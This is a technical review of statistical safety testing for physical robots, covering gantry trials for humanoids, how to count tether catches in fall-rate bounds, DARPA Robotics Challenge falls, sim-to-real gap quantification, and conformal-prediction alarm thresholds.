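UniLab is a software toolkit for training robot policies in simulation. Its *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware* describes a similar process for the Unitree G1. The robot first hangs from a gantry while the policy runs with the motors disabled, so that engineers can check the sensor data. They then enable the motors while an operator holds the robot, to confirm that each command reaches the right joint. Next, the robot performs its motion under the gantry at half speed. After that, it stands freely and moves at full speed, and the engineers then remove the gantry.

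UniLab warns against skipping the step with the motors disabled, because mistakes in the order of joints or axes are easiest to catch then. The X2's scrambled heading was such a mistake, but it would probably have gone unnoticed on a motionless robot. To catch it at this step, an engineer would have to turn the hanging robot by hand and check that the heading data changed correctly.

Moving at half speed is not always easier than moving at full speed. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues point out in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that slow walking requires precise control of the pressure under the standing foot, whereas a faster walk can rely on where the next foot lands. A robot could therefore pass at one speed and fail at the other. Half-speed runs are useful for finding faults, but they don't count towards a bound for full speed.

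UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers* describes the software that should sit between the policy and the motors. This layer rejects invalid commands, limits how far and how fast the joint targets can move, and raises a fault if the robot leans too far. UniLab recommends testing the layer alone by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. Engineers check that it rejects a command that is not a valid number and brings a joint angle outside the permitted range back to the limit. They also cut off the policy's commands mid-run and check that the controller enters its safe state. UniLab's code includes a simulated prototype but no production safety loop for the motors, so a team has to build one before running these tests on hardware.

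The tests show whether the software responds as designed, but not whether the robot is still standing afterwards. UniLab's operator stop, for example, disables the motor torque immediately. This is harmless on a gantry, but a free-standing G1 would collapse. Before removing the gantry, engineers should trigger each kind of stop while the robot stands with the rope slack, and check whether the rope has to catch it.

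### Tethers that measure or vary their support

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the gantry with a robot arm that holds a small humanoid, ToddlerBot, by four elastic ropes. A sensor on the arm measures the force in the ropes, so the support they provide can be recorded, which an ordinary rope does not allow. The arm gives way horizontally when the robot moves, and over the course of training it lowers by 2 cm until the ropes carry almost no weight. If the robot pitches too far or pulls hard to the side, the system records a failure and the arm lifts the robot for another attempt.

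The researchers built the arm to train policies, but their experiments also show how strongly the arm's support can distort a test. When they kept the arm at its higher position throughout training, the policy's score rose quickly but then collapsed in the evaluation, where the arm was only 2 cm lower. When they prevented the arm from moving horizontally, it often dragged the robot backward.

They also measured the rope forces while the robot walked on a treadmill. With two policies that had no real-world training, the ropes carried vertical forces of 3.4 and 3.7 N, roughly a tenth of the robot's weight. With the policy trained under the sinking arm, they carried about 1 N, or 3%. An observer without a force sensor might have recorded all three as walking.

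The arm in this experiment can lift only 5 kg, which is enough for the 3.4 kg ToddlerBot. For full-sized humanoids, Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a bridge crane with force sensing. A team that only wants to know when its gantry is supporting the robot could probably use a load sensor on the rope.

### How to count a catch

Suppose engineers run 50 walking trials with the robot attached to a slack rope, and the rope catches it three times. In each of those three trials, the robot might have fallen or might have recovered with one more step. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its fall rate depends on how many of the three catches the engineers count as falls.

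| Treatment of the three catches | Runs | Falls | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three would have been falls | 50 | 3 | 14.8% |
| Two would have been falls | 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| One would have been a fall | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| None would have been a fall | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Drop the three runs | 47 | 0 | 6.2% |

Dropping the runs may seem neutral, but it gives almost the same bound as assuming that the robot would have recovered every time.

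Excluding the runs in which the rope catches the robot biases the estimated fall rate downward, because the rope does so when the robot is in trouble. If the rope catches every fall, all the remaining runs will be clean, however bad the robot is. A robot that falls half the time would have about 50 clean runs left out of 100, which would give an upper bound of 5.8% on its fall rate. Statisticians call this informative censoring, meaning that observation ends early for a reason related to the outcome.

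Dropping runs that an operator stopped also makes the robot look safer than it is, since an operator usually presses the button because the robot looks unsafe. If an operator stops a run because of a fire alarm, the engineers can drop it and repeat it. A stop for a low battery is harder to classify, because if low voltage makes the robot less stable, dropping the run will again make it look safer than it is. *No Falls, No Resets* reports that, at a competition in 2015, the team had to change several settings that had worked reliably in its own tests, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

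A team could replay each caught run in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the catch. The result would depend on how well the simulator models foot contact and free balance, which the X2 team could not validate. Without better evidence, the safest choice is to count every catch and every safety-related stop as a violation.

Even then, the 14.8% describes how often the robot falls or needs catching while attached to the rope. It also bounds the fall rate without the rope if the robot falls no more often without it than it falls or needs catching with it. Engineers have to justify this assumption separately, and more gantry runs do not make it more likely to be true.

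A load sensor makes the assumption easier to defend. The engineers could count a run as a catch whenever the rope force exceeds 1% of the robot's weight. In the remaining runs, if the robot's centre of mass is 0.7 m high, a sideways pull at that height could shift the balance by at most the equivalent of 0.7 cm. The gantry also has to follow the robot so that the robot can turn and travel as it would in use. Neither measure accounts for differences in how people operate a robot when they know it can't hit the floor.

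### Robots with and without safety lines at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a US government competition for disaster-response robots. At the Trials in December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight tasks (DARPA, 2013). The robots had safety lines, or belays. Popular Science's *Death By Slapstick* reports that the robots "fell like crazy", but Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* says there were few good videos of falls because the lines caught them.

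For the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Finals in June 2015, the organisers removed the robots' safety tethers. The rules reported in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Announces Tasks for DRC Finals* also banned power cables and wired communication. If a robot needed human help after a fall, its team lost at least 10 of its 60 minutes.

The teams could rehearse on the course the day before the competition. Few robots fell, so reporters expected falls to be rare, but IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes many on the first day of competition, with some robots falling several times. The low number of falls in the rehearsal was misleading partly because some teams had skipped many of the attempts most likely to end in one. Atkeson and colleagues, from the joint Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University team (WPI-CMU), say they and another team, IHMC, skipped most of the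 tasks because the organisers did not allow belays. They believed a fall would damage their robot beyond repair.

After the Finals, they collected voluntary reports from the teams on what had gone wrong. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Three teams, including their own, had software bugs that caused falls or other problems despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course. One of these bugs helped cause IHMC's fall on the stairs. Another team's robot fell coming off the rough terrain after misjudging the ground height by 4 cm. They found no evidence that moving too fast caused falls.

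WPI-CMU was the only team that tried every task on both days without a fall or human rescue. Its software used the balance model to detect when the robot was about to push itself over, then stopped the current movement but kept the balance controller running. The team credits this software with preventing two falls at the Finals. The robot had never climbed a full staircase before the event because the belay system was too short and the team did not trust the robot to climb without it. It climbed the stairs twice at the Finals without falling, but two runs only put an upper bound of 78% on the fall rate.

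Teams also disagreed about how belays affect operators. Some banned them early in development because they thought belays made operators too cautious. IHMC found that when a fall was no longer fatal, its robot walked faster and fell less often because the operators changed their behaviour. Removing a belay might therefore make operators better or worse, depending on the team.

Comparing the two events can't isolate the effect of the belays, because the Finals were also harder and the robots had to work without power cables. The accounts do not give the number of falls per attempt, so they are not enough to calculate a fall rate for either year.

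### What to decide before removing the rope

A stage gate is a written rule for when testing may move to the next stage. One example is the X2 team's clean rehearsal before each live run. UniLab's guide lists what to confirm in its first two steps, but it doesn't specify how many runs are needed, or how many times the gantry may catch the robot, before the gantry can be removed.

Engineers should write this rule before they see any results, because after a catch they can usually find a reason not to count it, such as the operator reacting too early or the strap getting in the way. In the example of 50 runs, excluding all three catches would lower the bound from 14.8% to 5.8%.

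For the walking robot, the gate could require 93 crossings on a slack rope with at most one catch. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the rate of falls and catches on the rope is at most 5%. A robot with a true rate of 1% would pass about three times out of four. The gate would define a catch by rope force and also count operator stops and watchdog alarms as catches. It would list the few permitted reasons for repeating a run and require floors and starting positions that match the robot's intended use. If the team changed the policy, the joint limits or the filters, the count would restart from zero.

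The gate should also list what the gantry trials could not test, such as climbing a full flight of stairs or running on battery power. Passing the gate provides no evidence about those conditions, so the first free runs should leave them out or take place where a fall can't hurt anyone.

The free runs also test the gantry result's assumption that the robot falls no more often without the rope. If its fall rate without the rope were 5%, it would have only about a 1% chance of falling three or more times in its first ten free crossings. A team that saw this many falls should conclude that the rope had been helping, or that something else had changed, and put the robot back on the gantry.

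## Measuring model error on a quadruped and a small wheeled robot

Engineers can measure a simulator's error by starting the robot and its model in the same state, giving both the same command, and comparing where they are a moment later. Counting safety violations doesn't measure this error. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, made this comparison on a quadruped and a small wheeled robot. They then added disturbances as large as the measured error to the model and tested their controllers in it. Measuring the error is much safer than a trial of the actual task because the robot needs no obstacles around it. If the method works, it needs hardware runs only to measure the error.

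One of the robots was a small wheeled machine at the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The other was a quadruped. The researchers described both with a unicycle model, which has only a position (x, y) and a heading θ. In one step of length Δt, at a commanded speed v and turn rate ω, the model predicts

x' = x + Δt·v·cos θ,  y' = y + Δt·v·sin θ,  θ' = θ + Δt·ω

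The quadruped's built-in walking controller turns these commands into leg movements 1,000 times a second. The model does not represent leg movements or falls, so the researchers could use it to check whether the quadruped avoids obstacles but not whether it stays upright.

### From the largest sampled error to a bound

Akella and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the largest possible distance between the observed next state and the model's prediction, over all starting states and commands. Nobody can test every combination, so they test N random ones and use the largest error, r. The true gap may be larger than r, but they can bound how often an error will exceed r.

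Suppose the engineers accept that a share ε of errors may exceed their bound, and let q be the error size that exactly this share exceeds. The largest sampled error is below q only if all N sampled errors are below q. If the samples are independent, the probability of this is (1 − ε)^N. With confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

r is therefore at least q, which means that at most a share ε of all errors exceed r. This is the same formula as for violation-free trials, although here the engineers set the limit after seeing the data.

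The result is a simple case of scenario optimization, a method for choosing values that should satisfy a constraint in every possible situation when engineers can check only N random ones. If the constraints are convex and there are d values to choose, the probability that the solution fails in more than a share ε of all situations is at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i of the N samples. The single number r has d = 1, which leaves only (1 − ε)^N. If the engineers wanted separate limits for position and heading, d would be 2, and they would need 473 samples instead of 299 to bound the share at 1% with 95% confidence, as in a test that allows one violation.

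### Measuring the gap and verifying the controller

For each observation, the robot drove to a random point in the arena. Once it was within 0.1 m of that point, the researchers recorded its state and gave it a random speed and turn rate. They then compared the model's prediction with the robot's actual state one model step later, which was 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the quadruped. The robot continued with the same command for a second or more so that the next observation would start from a fresh position. The researchers argue that this made the samples effectively independent.

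For the wheeled robot, the largest of 600 errors was 0.198. With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of errors sampled in this way exceed that value. Fewer than 0.5% of the team's full set of 2,400 observations exceeded it. That set included the original 600 and came from the same procedure, so the check supports the assumption of independence but provides no evidence about other conditions. For the quadruped, the team made only 100 observations, which bound the share of errors above the largest observed at 3%.

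In the enlarged model, the simulator adds a random disturbance no larger than the measured gap at every step. The researchers placed obstacles, starting points and goals at random on a grid and counted a run as safe if the robot went 200 steps without a collision. The quadruped had five fixed obstacles, while the wheeled robot had ten fixed and three moving ones. A controller passed if it completed about 300 runs without a collision, which gives 95% confidence that its collision rate in the enlarged model is at most 1%.

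The team tried at least ten controllers for each robot, which weakens the guarantee. If ten controllers each collided in 1% of runs, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. They ran the final controllers through 20,000 more simulated scenarios and the bound held, which removes most of this concern.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the state includes both position and heading, so the figure of 0.198 combines metres and radians. In one step, the wheeled robot can drive at most 0.7 cm and turn at most 0.10 radians, or 6 degrees. A position error of 0.198 m would be 30 times the distance it can drive, so most of the error is probably in the heading. If the robot was still turning one way at full speed when commanded to turn the other way, it would miss its predicted heading by about 0.21 radians. A delayed response could therefore explain most of the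 gap.

However, the disturbance defined in the paper affects position as well as heading. It would typically move the simulated robot about 9 cm along each axis every 0.033 seconds, on a grid with cells 40 cm wide. It is hard to see how any controller could steer around obstacles under those conditions. The team may have applied the disturbance differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Both controllers then ran on the real robots in new random scenarios, without further tuning. The wheeled robot completed 40 runs and the quadruped 10, all without failure. These runs alone put an upper bound of 7.2% on the wheeled robot's failure rate and 25.9% on the quadruped's. Any claim that the real robots are 99% safe therefore depends on the argument from the enlarged model.

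### One step and a whole run

The bound on the error covers a single step, but a run has up to 200 steps. A union bound limits the chance that any error in a run exceeds the gap by adding up the chances for each step. The total is 200 × 0.5%, or 100%, for the wheeled robot and 600% for the quadruped. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out an error larger than the gap in every run of either robot.

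If errors larger than the gap were independent between steps and as frequent as the bounds allow, 37% of the wheeled robot's runs and 0.2% of the quadruped's would have none. Consecutive errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a slipping wheel or a low battery affects many steps in a row. An error larger than the gap won't necessarily cause a collision, since the robot may have plenty of room, but the test in the enlarged model doesn't cover what happens after one.

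By this argument, engineers would have to limit the share of larger errors to 0.005% per step to keep 99% of runs within the gap. This takes about 60,000 observations without any larger error, or a week of continuous driving at ten seconds per observation. The largest of 60,000 errors would probably also exceed 0.198, which would make the enlarged model harder to pass.

The engineers could instead record the largest error in each complete run of the final controller. With 299 runs, they could put a 1% upper bound on the share of runs with an error larger than any recorded. But if none of those runs contained a violation, they could put the same bound on the violation rate without a model. The one-step gap is useful mainly because engineers can measure it once and reuse it for many controllers.

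The same three researchers had compared whole runs earlier that year. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), they commanded a Unitree A1 quadruped to walk at speeds from 0.2 m/s backward to 0.3 m/s forward. They scored each run by how well the robot held the commanded speed. A positive score meant that the robot didn't overshoot too far in the first half second and stayed close to the target for the next second.

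They used Bayesian optimization to search for the speed at which the simulated and real scores differed most. This method fits a curve to the results so far, with a margin of uncertainty, and then tests the speed where the difference could be largest. The upper bound on the average difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees. The bounds for grass and sand fell between these values.

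The simulator's worst average score was at least 0.014. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives a lower bound of −0.091 for the real robot's worst average score. The robot's worst laboratory run scored −0.045. The negative bound means only that the researchers could not rule out failure, though they treat it as a prediction of failure. They think the battery was losing voltage, so the motors could no longer reach the top speed. On the other surfaces, the robot failed by slipping. The search chose the speeds and directions most likely to cause trouble, and two of the failures were catastrophic. A search like this therefore belongs in a stage where the robot can fall safely.

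Because this method compares scores for complete runs, it avoids adding up errors over many steps. But it bounds only the average score at the worst speed, so individual runs can be worse. It also assumes a limit on how sharply the score can change with speed. If that limit is too low, the search may stop before finding the worst speed.

Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, had tried a similar approach on a simulated Segway, with a noisier copy of the simulator in place of the real machine. Their method needed 128 tests, compared with 385 for testing the noisy Segway directly, but it gave a weaker result. Its lower bound on the safety score was 0, with at least 84% probability, while the direct tests gave a lower bound of 0.31 with at least 92% probability.

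### Errors that push steadily one way

The largest sampled error limits the size of the disturbances in the enlarged model, but how they vary from step to step is a separate assumption. In the 2022 verification, the simulator drew each disturbance independently and uniformly from all those up to the size of the gap. Pushes to the left and right were therefore equally likely at each step, and they largely cancelled out over a run.

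A real robot may have one worn wheel or walk on a slope, so its errors can point the same way for the whole run. If r is the size of the gap and nothing corrects the drift, 200 random disturbances typically move the robot about 6r along any one axis. A steady push of size r moves it 200r, and a push a tenth as large moves it 20r. A controller will correct some of this drift, but one tuned against random disturbances may let the robot settle slightly to one side of its path and pass too close to an obstacle.

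In another respect, the random disturbances are probably too harsh. Half of them are larger than 0.79r, while r is the largest of hundreds of real errors, most of which may be much smaller. Passing the test therefore shows that a controller can cope with strong jitter but provides little evidence that it can cope with a weak, constant pull. To cover both, engineers would have to show that the controller is safe against every sequence of disturbances up to the size of the gap.

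### States the sampling missed

The bound also holds only if states and commands occur as often as they did during sampling, when the robot drove to random points in the arena and received random commands. A controller that has to avoid moving obstacles may brake and switch turning direction much more often.

Suppose errors exceed the gap whenever the robot suddenly reverses a fast turn, and at no other time, and such reversals made up 0.5% of the sampled observations. If the controller makes them in 10% of its steps, errors will exceed the gap in 10% of steps, or about 20 times in a run of 200 steps. More generally, if no group of states and commands occurs more than c times as often under the controller as in the sample, the share of errors above the gap is at most c·ε. In this example, c is 10% / 0.5% = 20.

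Engineers can check this with the hardware runs they make anyway, by comparing each recorded step with the model's prediction. Akella and colleagues plot some of the quadruped's movements this way, and the plotted movements lie inside the predicted region. If no error in the wheeled robot's 40 runs had exceeded the gap, the upper bound on the share of runs with a larger error would be 7.2% under the controller the team wanted to use.

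For the humanoid that crosses a room, even collecting the samples would be difficult. Engineers can send a slow quadruped to a random point and give it a random command. But a humanoid's state includes its tilt, speed and leg positions, and the most important errors probably occur when it is already stumbling. Engineers would have to make the robot stumble on purpose, with a gantry to catch it.

### Gaps that vary with state and command

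A single error limit also has to apply everywhere, so if the model is accurate on a straight path but poor in sharp turns, the controller must be as cautious on the straight path as in the turns. A gap function instead gives a separate error limit for each state or command.

Akella (2023), in *Reliable Controller Synthesis*, learned a limit on model error for each position of a real drone while it flew. The model assumed that the drone moved at exactly the commanded velocity, and the software compared this with its actual movement every 0.02 seconds. The software took the largest error in each group of 60 consecutive steps, added a margin, and fitted a smooth surface to the results to get the limits. Each limit was meant to exceed 95% of the errors at its position.

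The drone learned its error limits from one lap of its course, less than a minute of data. With these limits, it completed later laps at least twice as fast, including in a crosswind of 2 m/s, and up to five times as fast when it flew 15 cm above the floor. The experiment shows that a drone can learn a useful error limit quickly, but Akella measured lap times rather than safety.

The formal guarantee also weakens as the drone collects data. Each group of 60 errors has about a 95% chance of containing at least one above its own 95% limit, but the proof holds only if every group contains one. The guaranteed probability falls to about 62% after ten groups, or 12 seconds of flight, and to 9% after a minute.

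Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, aim for a guarantee that is not probabilistic. They compare a simple mathematical model with a more detailed simulator, which they assume closely matches reality. Their experiments therefore use a simulator in place of the real system, PyBullet for a pendulum and Gazebo for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

Their method covers the whole range of states with a grid so fine that every state lies within a distance h of a grid point. At each grid point, they try every permitted command and record the one-step error of each state variable. They then fit a function g that is at least as large as all these errors and as small as possible elsewhere. Between grid points, they assume that the error is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of change in the state. If L is the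 sum of this limit for the error and the corresponding limit for g, then for every state x and command u

error(x, u) ≤ g(x, u) + L·h

The nearest grid point is at most h away, and over that distance the error and the fitted function together can change by at most L·h.

The researchers describe this as a guarantee with "100% correctness", but it depends on L, which they estimate from a finite number of samples. If they missed a place where the error changes more sharply, their L is too small and the bound can fail there. For a legged robot, the assumption may not hold at all. When a foot touches the floor slightly earlier than the model predicts, the leg's speed changes almost instantly, so a tiny difference in the starting state can cause a large error.

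The grid also requires a lot of data. The pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and its speed, and 25 permitted torques. With h = 0.0022, covering its small range of states takes at least 650,000 one-step comparisons. Collecting them in PyBullet and fitting the function took about two hours. Collecting them on hardware, at ten seconds each, would take eleven weeks. For a robot with 12 state variables, halving the grid spacing would multiply the number of grid points by 4,096.

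For the TurtleBot, the stated spacing would require at least 100 billion comparisons, far more than Gazebo could plausibly run in the reported 7.3 hours. The team probably took a shortcut, such as assuming that the error is the same everywhere on the floor. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real floor the error could change where the surface is wet.

In both experiments, a controller designed with the simple model alone failed in the detailed simulator. The pendulum left its permitted range, and the TurtleBot hit an obstacle. After the researchers added the gap function and redesigned the controllers, both systems stayed safe in the runs shown. The trade-off for the pendulum was a smaller set of starting states from which the controller could keep it in range. Unlike the random test of 2022, this kind of design is meant to withstand any sequence of errors within the limits,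 including a steady push.

The published numbers for the TurtleBot raise the same problem as the Robotarium's gap. The robot can drive at most 1 cm in a step, but the gap function allows position errors of more than 6 cm along each axis. No controller could guarantee that the robot would avoid an obstacle if an error could move it six times as far as its motors could. The paper omits the controller's details for lack of space, so readers can't tell how the team found a controller with that guarantee.

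*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network to represent the gap function.

### When the detailed simulator is noisy

The 2024 guarantee assumed that the detailed simulator always does the same thing from the same state, but Gazebo's behavior varies because it includes random noise. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026), the same researchers ran a controller based on their earlier gap function 1,000 times from one starting point. It collided 44 times, even though the guarantee was supposed to be 100% correct.

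Their new version repeats each command 1,000 times from each grid point and compares the average result with the simple model. It adds an allowance for the error in that average, using Chebyshev's inequality. For an assumed variance M and n repeats, the inequality limits the probability that the measured average is off by more than δ to

M / (δ²·n)

With the new gap function, the redesigned TurtleBot controller completed 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point without a collision. This puts the collision rate from that starting point in that simulator below 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the new controller is clearly better there.

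The theorem covers only the average path, so it guarantees less than this experiment shows. If half the runs in a corridor hit the left wall and half hit the right wall, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The team acknowledges this limit and plans to work on guarantees for individual runs. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, so the stated probability doesn't hold for all of them at once.

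The paper gives a probability of 95.95% for the TurtleBot, but putting its stated variances, allowances and number of repeats into its formulas gives about 57%. The same inputs give a position gap of about 2 cm instead of the published 11 cm. Some of the printed values are probably wrong, and without the correct ones readers can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

As in 2024, all the experiments compare a simple model with a simulator, and the researchers leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. That would be slow with their current method. At ten seconds per repeat, testing one command from one grid point 1,000 times would take a real robot almost three hours.

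## Safety thresholds set by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require engineers to measure a model's error state by state, which takes too long on most real robots. Instead, they take a detector that predicts danger and use recorded runs to decide how sensitive its alarm should be. They can then limit how often the alarm misses a danger without knowing how inaccurate the detector is.

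Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used the method on a real Franka arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or filled with rice, and the safety constraint is not to spill. While the arm moves, a neural network called a world model predicts what the robot's sensors will show about one second ahead. A classifier then estimates the probability of a spill from that prediction. If the probability reaches a threshold, a shield overrides the pouring policy and holds the arm still.

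The team built two versions of the predictor. One uses only a wrist camera, which cannot see inside the bottle, and the other adds a touch sensor on a finger. They then let a filled bottle spill 50 times. In more than half of these runs, the camera-only version predicted a spill probability below 20% for the movement that caused the spill. The version with touch did so once. A shield using the camera-only version and a 50% threshold would have missed most of the spills.

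### From 50 spills to a threshold

The team set its thresholds by split conformal prediction, which uses separate runs to train the network and to set the threshold. The 50 spills form the calibration set. Each gets a score of 1 minus the highest spill probability predicted for the movement that caused it, so a higher score means the detector did worse.

The engineers choose the share a of dangers that the alarm may miss. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank

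⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The team chose a = 12%, which gives 51 × 0.88 = 44.88, so it took the 45th score. Converted back into a probability, this score gave a threshold of 2% for the camera alone and 24% with touch.

If the next spill happens under the same conditions as the first 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The shield misses the spill only if its score ranks in the top six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. This assumes the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under fixed conditions satisfy this assumption.

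This argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so a poor detector can meet the same limit, though it will raise more false alarms. The team tested each version on the real arm with 50 new pours from a filled bottle and 50 from an empty one.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for predicted spill probability | 2% | 24% |
| Filled bottle: spills the shield missed | 7 of 50 (14%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
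| Empty bottle: false alarms | 41 of 50 (82%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Seven misses in 50 (14%) are compatible with the 12% target. The camera-only shield meets that target by stopping almost every pour, including most harmless ones.

The test ended each run as soon as the shield took over, so it measured how often the shield reacted but not whether holding a tilted bottle motionless prevents the spill. In another task in the same paper, a safety filter had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. The camera-only filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials because it had not learned that lifting would help, and a better threshold can't fix that kind of failure.

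### An average over calibration sets

The 12% is an average over all the sets of 50 spills the team might have collected. The set it did collect may have been unusually easy for the detector, which would make the threshold too lenient. With 50 spills and this rule, there is a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above about 20%.

Suppose engineers want a tilt limit that 99% of the walking robot's crossings stay within. They record the largest tilt in each of 99 crossings and set a = 1%. The rank is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the limit is the largest of the 99 recorded tilts. The share of future crossings that stay within this limit, called the coverage, is 99% on average.

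However, the coverage is below a given value c with probability c^99, by the same argument as for the largest sampled model error. For c = 97% this is about 5%, so about one calibration set in twenty gives a limit that more than 3% of crossings exceed. For c = 99% it is 37%, so more than a third of calibration sets give less than the advertised 99% coverage.

Getting 99% coverage with 95% confidence takes 299 crossings, as in a test without violations. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general rule. For coverage τ and confidence 1 − δ, it uses the lowest rank k for which

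P(at most k − 1 of n runs fall within the true τ level) ≥ 1 − δ

With 473 crossings, for instance, the engineers could use the second-largest tilt instead of the largest.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) discusses who can accept a guarantee that holds only on average. It can suit a driver who rarely meets more than one serious danger and so cares about the chance that the alarm fails on that one occasion. A company with a large fleet also has to worry about many failures at the same time. If it installs the same threshold on 1,000 robots and the calibration set was unlucky, all 1,000 will miss too many dangers.

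### Why a detector needs at least 19 unsafe runs

The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the alarm doesn't sound, so engineers have to calibrate it on unsafe runs. More safe runs can reduce false alarms but provide no information about misses.

Suppose the engineers have n unsafe runs and make the alarm just sensitive enough to catch all of them. The next unsafe run still has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being harder to detect than any of these, so the alarm could miss it. To bring that probability down to 5%, n has to be at least 19. With 18 runs, the threshold would have to be the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the engineers can guarantee a miss probability of at most 5% only by leaving the alarm on permanently.

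Luo and colleagues built warning systems of this kind for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. Their version of the rule needs slightly more than 19 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate, and they recommend about 30 in practice. In many of their set-ups, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alert. They also proved that with too few unsafe examples, no system that relies only on the ranking of scores can avoid frequent false alarms. With n examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the false alarm rate is at least

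1 − (n + 1)ε

With ten unsafe examples and a 5% miss rate, at least 45% of safe situations would trigger an alarm.

Nineteen violations is a small number for a driving dataset, but it is a lot of falls for a humanoid. A robot that violates a constraint in 1% of its runs would need about 1,900 ordinary trials to produce 19 violations. Even then, the 5% miss rate would be an average, with a 5% chance that the true rate was above 14.6%. Limiting the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 unsafe runs, or about 5,900 trials. Both trial counts rise as the policy improves and violations become rarer.

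Engineers can cause violations on purpose. Kim and colleagues trained their policy to spill rice, which is harmless. A humanoid team could push its robot over on a gantry 59 times, but the guarantee would then cover only falls caused by pushes. A slip on wet tile may produce quite different detector readings, so the two kinds of fall may not be exchangeable.

Because unsafe runs are scarce, it helps to use each one for both training and calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system that learns from 25 unsafe runs and calibrates on the same 25. It was compared with a random forest, a standard classifier, which needed ten of those runs set aside for calibration. With ten calibration runs, the lowest average miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11, or 9%, while 25 runs allow 1/26, or 4%. Adding safe runs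 to the warning system's training data reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

### BOKBO and its simulated force limits

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Some systems generate several candidate movements and carry out the one that a scorer rates highest, even if all of them are dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) adds the option of doing nothing. A small network predicts the risk that the chosen movement would exceed a force limit, and the robot does nothing if that risk is above a threshold set by conformal prediction.

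The team trained, calibrated and tested BOKBO entirely in the MuJoCo simulator. The main experiment used 1,250 decisions from ten pick-and-place tasks, of which 500 trained the network, 375 set the threshold and 375 tested it. The team repeated this with hundreds of random splits. Without BOKBO, 8.6% of the executed movements exceeded their force limit. With a target of 5%, BOKBO reduced that share to 3.1% and acted in 80% of cases, while task success rose from 68% to 71%.

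These figures imply a miss rate and a false alarm rate, which the paper doesn't report. BOKBO missed roughly 29% of the violations, since about 2.5% of all decisions were executed and broke the limit, compared with 8.6% without it. It also declined about 15% of the safe movements. A threshold tuned on separate data without a guarantee did nearly as well in a typical split, with a violation rate of 3.4%, but in its bad splits the rate reached about 14%, compared with 6% for BOKBO.

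The paper's theorem states that at most 5% of executed movements will break the limit, but the calibration rule does not guarantee this. The rule limits the share of all decisions in which the robot executes a movement that breaks the limit. Without a detector, 8.6% of movements would break the limit. A detector that let the robot act in a random 58% of cases would satisfy the rule, since 58% of 8.6% is just under 5%, but 8.6% of the executed movements would still break the limit.

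The team got a similar result when it used the disagreement between candidate movements as the score. This score was almost unrelated to violations, and the violation rate among executed movements stayed within 5% in only 12% of the splits, compared with 86% for the trained network. The promised 5% therefore depends on how good the detector is, although a conformal guarantee is supposed to hold regardless.

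An average over tasks can also hide a poor result on one task. For ketchup bottles, the rate stayed within 5% in only 71% of splits. When the team calibrated each task separately, even the worst task stayed within 5% in 93% of splits. Separate calibration needs at least 19 calibration decisions for every task.

#### Where the force limits came from

The team first tried a limit of 50 newtons for every task and found violations in 45% of cases. Human demonstrations also exceeded this limit, including 92% of those with butter. The team therefore replayed 50 demonstrations of each task in the simulator and set each task's limit 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the peak forces, with a minimum of 50 newtons. These limits range from 50 newtons for cream cheese to 260 for butter.

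The limit of 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kg, is strangely high for picking up a pack of butter. It probably reflects how the simulator calculates contact more than what a real pack could withstand, so a real robot might stay within the limit and still crush the butter.

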